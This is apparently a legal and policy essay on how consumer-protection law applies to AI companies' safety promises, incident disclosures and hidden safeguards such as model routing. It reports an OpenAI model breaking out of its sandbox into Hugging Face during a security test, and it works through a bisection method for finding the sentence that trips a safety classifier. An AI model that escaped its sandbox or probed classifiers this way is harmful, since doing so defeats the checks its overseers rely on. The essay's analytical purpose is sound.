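The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement, and many states follow the test. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and if it is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that anybody lost money.

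OpenAI's published promise that ChatGPT defaults to the version for minors when its software is unsure whether a user is an adult could fail this test. Suppose that adults complain about being treated as children, so engineers switch off the default on 1 March, and nobody updates the web page. On 10 March a tester reports internally that some 15-year-olds are getting the adult version. The engineers restore the default on 12 April.

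The representation is an explicit promise that was true until 1 March. For the next six weeks, OpenAI publishes a false statement about how its product works. The engineers may not have known that the page existed, but this is no defence. The tester's report isn't essential to the case, but it would make the case much easier to prove.

The FTC asks how a reasonable consumer would understand a claim or, if the company aims the claim at a particular group such as teenagers, how a reasonable member of that group would. A parent who reads the page would expect the default to be on. A warning that "no system is perfect" would not help OpenAI much, because the default was off rather than working imperfectly. If the default had been on and the software had confidently mistaken a child for an adult, OpenAI would not have broken its promise, which covered only what happens when the software is unsure.

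**Materiality.** Parents may decide whether to let a child use ChatGPT based on this promise. The FTC presumes that explicit claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material, so OpenAI would have to show that the promise did not matter to parents.

Materiality is harder to establish when the danger is to the public rather than the customer. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI committed not to release a model with "High" capability, for example in biology, without safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. If it released such a model with a faulty filter for weapons questions, the statement would be false. But somebody who uses ChatGPT for recipes is in no more danger from the faulty filter than a neighbour who has never used it, and might have subscribed even if they had known about the fault. A state could answer that many people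 wouldn't pay a company that took such risks. In its complaint, Idaho refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", which would matter to consumers, but the state would still have to connect that threat to something OpenAI told them.

### Vague promises, precise promises and silence

| What the company publishes | If the safeguard lapses | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| "Built with safety in mind" | A court may treat the phrase as sales talk that nobody can prove false | Moderate, because the context may imply something more definite |
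| "If we are unsure of a user's age, we default to the version for minors" | The claim is false for as long as the default is off | Highest |
| Nothing about age | There is usually no deception | Lower, but the lapse may still be unfair |

The vague phrase in the table comes from OpenAI's page on parental controls. Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of it, as News From The States reported, and the Florida Attorney General (2026) responds, "Not so." The phrase might mean very little on a poster, but because this page advises parents, a court could decide that it implies OpenAI has tested the product on teenagers and fixed the worst problems. Florida also has other claims if the deception claim fails. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), it brought ten counts, including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. Fraud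 generally requires proof that the company knew its statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, so internal test reports matter more for that claim than under the FTC's standard.

The FTC has acted against companies over precise promises before. In 2014 Uber assured customers that it closely monitored employee access to their data. The FTC alleged that Uber stopped using its automated monitoring system less than a year after introducing it, and the company settled in 2017.

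A company that says nothing about a safety problem faces less legal risk than one that makes a false claim, but it can still break the law. In *International Harvester* (1984), a manufacturer had failed to warn farmers properly that hot fuel could spray out of its tractors when they opened the fuel cap. The FTC found this unfair but not deceptive, so it had to meet the test for unfairness, which is usually harder than showing that a statement was false. A company loses the advantage of silence if it talks about safety but leaves out a serious problem, because the omission can make its statements misleading.

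A precise promise that the company may not keep is therefore the riskiest of the three, but it is also the most useful to parents and researchers, because they can check it. A lawyer who wanted only to avoid lawsuits would replace it with a slogan. The company could instead leave the promise in place, publish its limits, such as the share of minors the software misses, and announce any change the day it happens. In the example, announcing the change in one sentence on the web page on 1 March would have removed most of the deception claim, though parents might have complained about the change itself.

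### Does this punish candour?

Suppose two companies each have a model with 40 dangerous faults. The careful company finds 30 and fixes 27, leaving 13 in its model. The careless one finds 4 and fixes 2, leaving 38. The careful company still looks worse to a lawyer who sees only the files, because it has 30 written reports of dangerous faults, including 3 it knew about and did not fix, while the careless one has 4 reports and 2 known faults left unfixed.

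News publishers have already used OpenAI's internal tools against it in the copyright lawsuit. In 2026 public statements were useful to its opponents too.

| What became public | How others used it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, 21 July | Fifteen states wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, Alabama opened an investigation, a public interest law group sued, and Arkansas cited the incident in its complaint |
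| The Axios report on tens of thousands of potential incidents, 26 September | Florida cited it two days later when it asked a court for an injunction |
| Altman's remark to Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits | Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted it when she announced her lawsuit |

In their letter, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) accused OpenAI of having "unleashed" an experimental model without reasonable controls. They told the company to stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could run them responsibly (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), and asked it to protect whistleblowers. Six of the eight states that sued in October had signed the letter. The Alabama Attorney General is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's deceptive-practices law. Altman's remark, reported in *Kansas AG moves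 to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026), was more candid than most companies' statements about risk. A chief executive who saw how Bird used it might say less next time.

Still, the evidence that disclosure is penalised is mixed. Hugging Face had its own reasons to find out who broke in, so OpenAI might not have been able to keep the July incident secret for long. The states also object to the break-in itself, and would presumably have objected at least as strongly if they had learned of it from someone else. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in security tests hack others. Under that rule, OpenAI would owe Hugging Face for the damage whether or not it disclosed the incident.

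Supporters of the lawsuits can also reply that false assurance does harm, since a parent who believes that ChatGPT is safe for a suicidal teenager may supervise less. Deception law punishes a company for telling customers something that its own records contradict, not for finding a fault, and a company that discloses the fault has a good defence. This answers much of the objection for published test results. It is less convincing for the careful company's internal reports, because the company may have to hand over all 30 even if it never claimed that its model was free of faults.

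Hiding an incident can create legal liability of its own. In 2016, hackers stole Uber's data on 57 million people while the FTC was already investigating the company. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, hid the theft from the agency, and a jury convicted him of obstruction in 2022. Investors can also sue a company that sells shares to the public if it hides a serious risk, which helps explain why Anthropic was so frank about the FTC. These penalties deter companies from hiding incidents they know about, but like the penalties for losing evidence, they give companies no reason to run tests that might reveal others.

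Mandatory reporting could remove the advantage of staying silent, because a careful company would no longer be the only one disclosing its faults. In October, after an incident involving Anthropic's use of government systems, Donald Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, told AI companies to notify the government immediately of incidents and to fix them. A duty to report works best for incidents that are hard to miss. If a company must report every fault it finds, it again has a reason to look less hard for them, unless the law also requires testing.

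### Protecting repairs and reports

Several existing rules let people fix or report a problem without giving their opponents as much ammunition.

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which might protect the filter OpenAI built after the New York Times sued, also applies to safety repairs, and most states have a similar rule. If OpenAI strengthened its sandbox after the July break-in, Hugging Face could not use the improvement to prove that the old sandbox was defective, but could use it to show that a better sandbox was feasible if OpenAI denied that. Many courts do not treat an investigation as a repair, so the report a company usually has to write to learn from an accident may be admissible even when the new sandbox is not. The rule also covers only repairs made after the injury in dispute. If a second escape harmed somebody else, that person could cite the repairs OpenAI made after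 the first as evidence.

The FTC must keep confidential whatever OpenAI and Anthropic give it under a civil investigative demand, and the public cannot obtain it through a freedom-of-information request. But the agency can use the documents in its own lawsuit, share them with state law enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential, and give them to Congress. The eight states could therefore see what OpenAI gives the FTC. Private plaintiffs can't get the documents from the FTC, but they can ask the company for the originals.

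Aviation goes much further. Since 1976 pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. When the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it generally waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it to NASA within ten days. Under a separate programme, the FAA can forgo fining an airline that promptly discloses a violation and fixes it. Congress has also barred people who sue for damages after a crash from using the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents.

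None of this covers an AI developer unless an aircraft is involved, and some of it would be hard to copy. Anonymity usually protects a pilot who files a report, because thousands of pilots make similar mistakes. But only a few companies train the most powerful models, so a report that an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face would identify OpenAI even without naming it. The airlines' programme is a better example to follow. To adopt something similar, the FTC could issue a policy statement, as it did for age checks, promising not to seek penalties over incidents that a company reported promptly and corrected. The promise should exclude companies that had lied to customers about the same problem, and it would not stop states from suing.

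### California's and New York's reporting laws

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, has applied since January 2026. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, unless the 24-hour rule for imminent danger applies. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers can't obtain them through a records request. But the state may share them with other agencies, and SB 53 gives companies no immunity from consumer law in return for reporting.

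California law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The best-known incident of the year, in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a security test and injured nobody, does not clearly fit any of these categories, so OpenAI might not have had to report it to California.

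SB 53's publication rules do more to prevent developers from staying silent. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. This closes the gap shown by the earlier weapons filter example, because California doesn't have to show that the statement affected anyone's decision to buy a subscription. But unlike the FTC's test, the law excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

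Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Companies can therefore withhold a description of how to defeat a safeguard, but embarrassment alone does not make a test result a trade secret. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it.

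New York's RAISE Act is due to apply from January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline gives the state earlier warning, but a company will know less about the cause when it reports. If its first account is wrong, the mistake may be cited in a complaint. A good-faith rule that also applied under consumer law would make it safer to report early.

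### Has disclosure fallen?

Nobody appears to have counted companies' safety disclosures before and after the FTC inquiry began, so the evidence is anecdotal. Most of it suggests that disclosure has continued. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly in safety tests. After the states sued in October, the company said it would keep sharing details of cases in which its AI misbehaved. That month, Curi wrote that incident disclosures were continuing.

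But the public learned about the tens of thousands of potential incidents from journalists, including some that had not been disclosed before. OpenAI and Anthropic are also under pressure from the White House to report, so their continued disclosure doesn't rule out an effect from the threat of lawsuits.

A simple count of disclosures could also mislead. If companies disclosed 5 of 50 incidents one year and 10 of 200 the next, the number of disclosures would double while the share fell from 10% to 5%. From 2027, California's emergency office has to publish anonymised annual summaries of the incidents reported to it. Researchers could compare these with what the companies tell the public, at least for the few incidents serious enough to meet the state's definition.

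## Safeguards that change the product without telling the customer

A safeguard can lead to a deception claim even when it works as designed. When someone asks a chatbot for something dangerous, the company's software may refuse, weaken the answer, or pass the request to another model. A customer who pays for a particular model would want to know when this happens, but an attacker could use the same information to reword the request until it gets through.

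### ChatGPT's switch of models

Paying ChatGPT users can pick a model from a menu. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI had found in tests that reasoning models, which take longer to work through a problem, follow safety guidelines more consistently.

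Later that month, people who used the older GPT-4o complained that a different model was answering them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 28 September that OpenAI was testing the new system. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), he wrote that ChatGPT might switch models for individual messages when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and would name the active model if asked. The Decoder noted that this covered more than the acute distress OpenAI had first described. The broader category may include someone who is grieving for a dog but is not in danger.

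Users could not turn the routing off or easily see when it happened, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. One user called the menu "basically UI theater". OpenAI had announced the change in advance on its website, but the answers carried no notice of it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that the company had improved how ChatGPT's default model responds to people in distress, reducing unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. The improvement makes switching models less necessary for people who use the default model, but it does not help those who want to keep using a different one.

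The same problem arose in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In February 2026 a subscriber noticed that it had become slower, checked the logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex (*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, 2026). By April, Codex notified users when OpenAI's software suspected a cyberattack and switched models, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026).

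### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately made the model give worse answers to users who asked for help building the most advanced AI models, without telling them. The company disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). After an outcry from AI researchers, Anthropic apologised within about a day and promised to make the safeguard visible.

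Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation of the trade-off. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests, presumably because people who don't know about it don't try to get round it.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect 0.03% of traffic, but the effect on a few customers could be much larger. If one customer in 1,000 did this kind of work and everyone sent the same number of requests, Anthropic would have weakened 30% of those customers' answers.

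### How the companies announce safeguards now

Anthropic and OpenAI now tell users about most of these interventions. The table draws on Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, an OpenAI help page, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* for developers.

| Product | What happens to a flagged request | What the user sees | What the user can do |
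|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | A less capable Claude model usually answers | A notice, and a label naming the model that answered | Turn switching off, so that the conversation pauses instead |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | Software runs an extra check, then releases or withholds the answer | A message about the check or "This content can't be shown" | Retry with a faster, less capable model |
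| OpenAI's cybersecurity models through the API | OpenAI may suspend access temporarily | An error code, `cyber_policy` | Contact support to appeal |

Anthropic also lists the subjects that trigger a switch and advises professional biologists not to rely on Fable 5.1. Customers might not expect that a file or web page Claude reads can cause a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious, or that Anthropic charges for some requests it blocks before Claude writes anything, but Anthropic discloses both.

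OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model. The overview does not mention telling those users. They can see that the model has refused, but they may not know that it would have answered someone else.

### The American test for omissions

The FTC's deception test covers omissions as well as false statements. ChatGPT's menu implies that the model a user picks will answer, so not disclosing the switch to another model could mislead a reasonable customer. People who subscribed for GPT-4o presumably cared which model they got, so the switch could be material even if the other model gave better advice. OpenAI could point to its September announcement, but many subscribers would never have seen it.

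The hidden limits in Fable 5 would have been easier to challenge. Anthropic showed a notice when it moved a cybersecurity or biology request to another model, so users who saw no notice could reasonably assume they were getting Fable's best answer. Arguing that the limits affected only a small share of traffic would be a weak defence. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that the FTC considers misleading even a small share of consumers can be enough.

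General warnings about errors would not help much either. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, points out that the major providers all warn that their chatbots make mistakes. But a customer would not learn from such a warning that the company sometimes makes the chatbot worse on purpose.

The requirement that an omission be material also limits what a company has to reveal. Customers choosing a product need to know that safeguards exist, what subjects they affect, and whether they can lead to a weaker answer. Few would choose differently if they knew the exact phrases or score that set off a classifier, so the company can keep these triggers secret.

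### European rules on omissions and changes

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) has a similar rule. A company may not omit information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, hide it or provide it too late, if this is likely to change the decision. The rule still applies after the sale because it also covers the decision to keep a product.

The EU's Directive 2019/770 (2019), on digital content and services, also limits how a company may change a service that people have already bought. It protects consumers but not businesses, so many of the developers who complained about Fable 5 would fall outside it. Article 19 allows a company to change a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract, on these conditions:

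- the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it;
- the consumer pays nothing extra;
- the company informs the consumer clearly.

If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer then has 30 days to cancel free of charge, unless the company lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost.

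Suppose a woman in Lyon buys a year's subscription to a chatbot because she likes one of its models. Three months later, the company starts switching her to another model whenever she writes about her mother's illness. Protecting people in distress is probably a valid reason for the change if the contract states it. A blog post is probably not clear enough notice, since she may never see it. Whether she can cancel depends on how often the switch happens and how much worse it makes the service for her. The company could avoid a cancellation by letting her keep the original model, but then the safeguard would not protect people in distress who made the same choice.

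Article 19 does not require a notice for every adjustment. A company that updates a classifier after an attacker gets past it can argue that it is only keeping the service as secure as the contract requires. A safeguard already in place when the consumer subscribed is not a change, but the service must still match its description and perform as consumers can reasonably expect. Nobody can reasonably expect a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, but a student might expect help with ordinary virology. If the service falls short of such expectations, the consumer must have expressly and separately accepted the shortfall when signing up, and a line in the terms is not enough.

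### The US order on "truthful outputs"

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides, or preempts, state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The deadline was 11 March 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited*. The FTC announced a proposal on 1 July, after a 2-0 vote, and took comments until the end of the month.

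The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December, and no court appears to have ruled on its theory. The agency also has little case law to build on. In March, TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) noted that none of the FTC's consumer cases on AI appeared to have produced a decision on the merits.

Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* and Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describe the argument, which has four steps.

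1. AI companies market their systems as tools that give the best answer the technology allows, so customers expect accuracy.
2. A company that secretly steers answers toward another goal is likely to be deceiving those customers. Ordinary mistakes don't count.
3. The company's motive makes no difference, even if it was trying to obey a state law.
4. A state law that requires a company to deceive its customers conflicts with federal law and is therefore invalid to that extent.

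A company can avoid the problem by telling users prominently and repeatedly what its system puts ahead of their requests. Arnold & Porter warn that the policy could affect both developers and businesses that adapt or use another company's model.

The FTC's main example is Colorado's law on AI discrimination. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the state had already repealed its original rules when the proposal came out. The FTC thinks the replacement has the same fault, because a developer could still be liable when a customer uses its product in a discriminatory way, and might quietly alter the system's answers to protect itself.

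### Objections to the FTC's theory

The phrase "truthful outputs" can cover two different changes. If hiring software wrongly rejects qualified minority applicants more often than other qualified applicants, correcting it makes it more accurate and deceives no employer. But if the developer makes the software shortlist equal shares of both groups regardless of qualifications, an employer who expected the best candidates has a reasonable complaint. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the consumer law group NCLC accuses the FTC of treating every attempt to correct bias as a loss of accuracy.

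Chatbots raise a further problem because many of their answers concern politics. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, argue that the FTC cannot police claims of accuracy without deciding what is accurate, and that the First Amendment bars it from doing so for non-commercial speech. In 2004 the agency's chair declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" deceived viewers. Szóka and colleagues accept that the FTC might have a case against an AI company that made specific false promises about health. Their objection is therefore weaker when a company hides a deliberate, checkable reduction in quality, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

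The claim that federal law overrides the state laws is the weakest part of the theory. ICLE, which favours national AI rules, points out that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law and that courts generally presume against preemption in consumer protection. It knows of no state AI law that makes obeying the FTC Act impossible. Steptoe suggests that a developer could comply with both state and federal law by telling customers prominently that its system puts compliance with state law first. If that works, the laws do not directly conflict. The FTC could still argue that state laws obstruct the purpose of the federal ban, but ICLE finds no support for this in the text of the Act.

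The theory matters for safety laws as well as discrimination laws. Accurate instructions for growing a pathogen are truthful output, so a state law requiring chatbots to withhold them would change truthful output. According to Spencer Fane, the FTC does not object in its proposal to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks, but many virology questions are legal and unrelated to hacking. An open refusal would be the safest response, because it doesn't mislead customers about what they are getting.

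### How much to tell the customer

A company can disclose a safeguard in increasing detail.

| Disclosure | What the customer learns | Cost in security |
|---|---|---|
| General notice | Safeguards may refuse a request, weaken an answer or change the model | Almost none |
| List of subjects and effects | Which subjects the safeguards affect, which model takes over and who pays | Low, because attackers already expect limits on weapons and hacking |
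| Notice at the moment of use | This answer was blocked, weakened or came from another model | Moderate, because attackers can test their wording |
| Reason at the moment of use | Which kind of danger the software detected | Higher, because attackers know which classifier to evade |
| Triggers | The phrases, scores or patterns that set off the safeguard | Severe |

Companies should provide the general notice and the list before a customer buys, and announce important changes directly to existing customers. They also need to tell customers at the moment of use if the product would otherwise imply that the chosen model has answered as well as it can. Giving the reason a safeguard was applied helps a customer with an innocent request to correct a mistake, but a company can keep the reason broad, such as "biology". Consumer law gives customers little claim to know what triggers the safeguards.

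How much a notice at the moment of use helps an attacker depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose one of 64 sentences in a prompt sets off a classifier. With a reliable notice, the attacker can test half the sentences, keep whichever half contains the problem, and repeat, finding the sentence in six attempts, since 2⁶ = 64. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge from the quality of the answer. If that judgment is right 80% of the time, the attacker needs about 13 attempts at each step, or 78 in all, to have a 95% chance of finding the sentence. Secrecy slows the attacker down and gives the company more chances to detect the attack, but it doesn't make the search impossible.

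A company can get much of the same protection by making repeated attempts harder. Anthropic says it charges for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks, and OpenAI suspends API access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. Both measures also affect innocent customers, who need a way to appeal, but the company can be open about each block.

Secrecy is less justified when the safeguard is meant to help the user, because someone who writes to ChatGPT about a bereavement is not usually trying to defeat a classifier. If a label named the model, a few users might reword their messages to avoid the switch, but the rest would know which model they were using without being told that the software had classified them as distressed.
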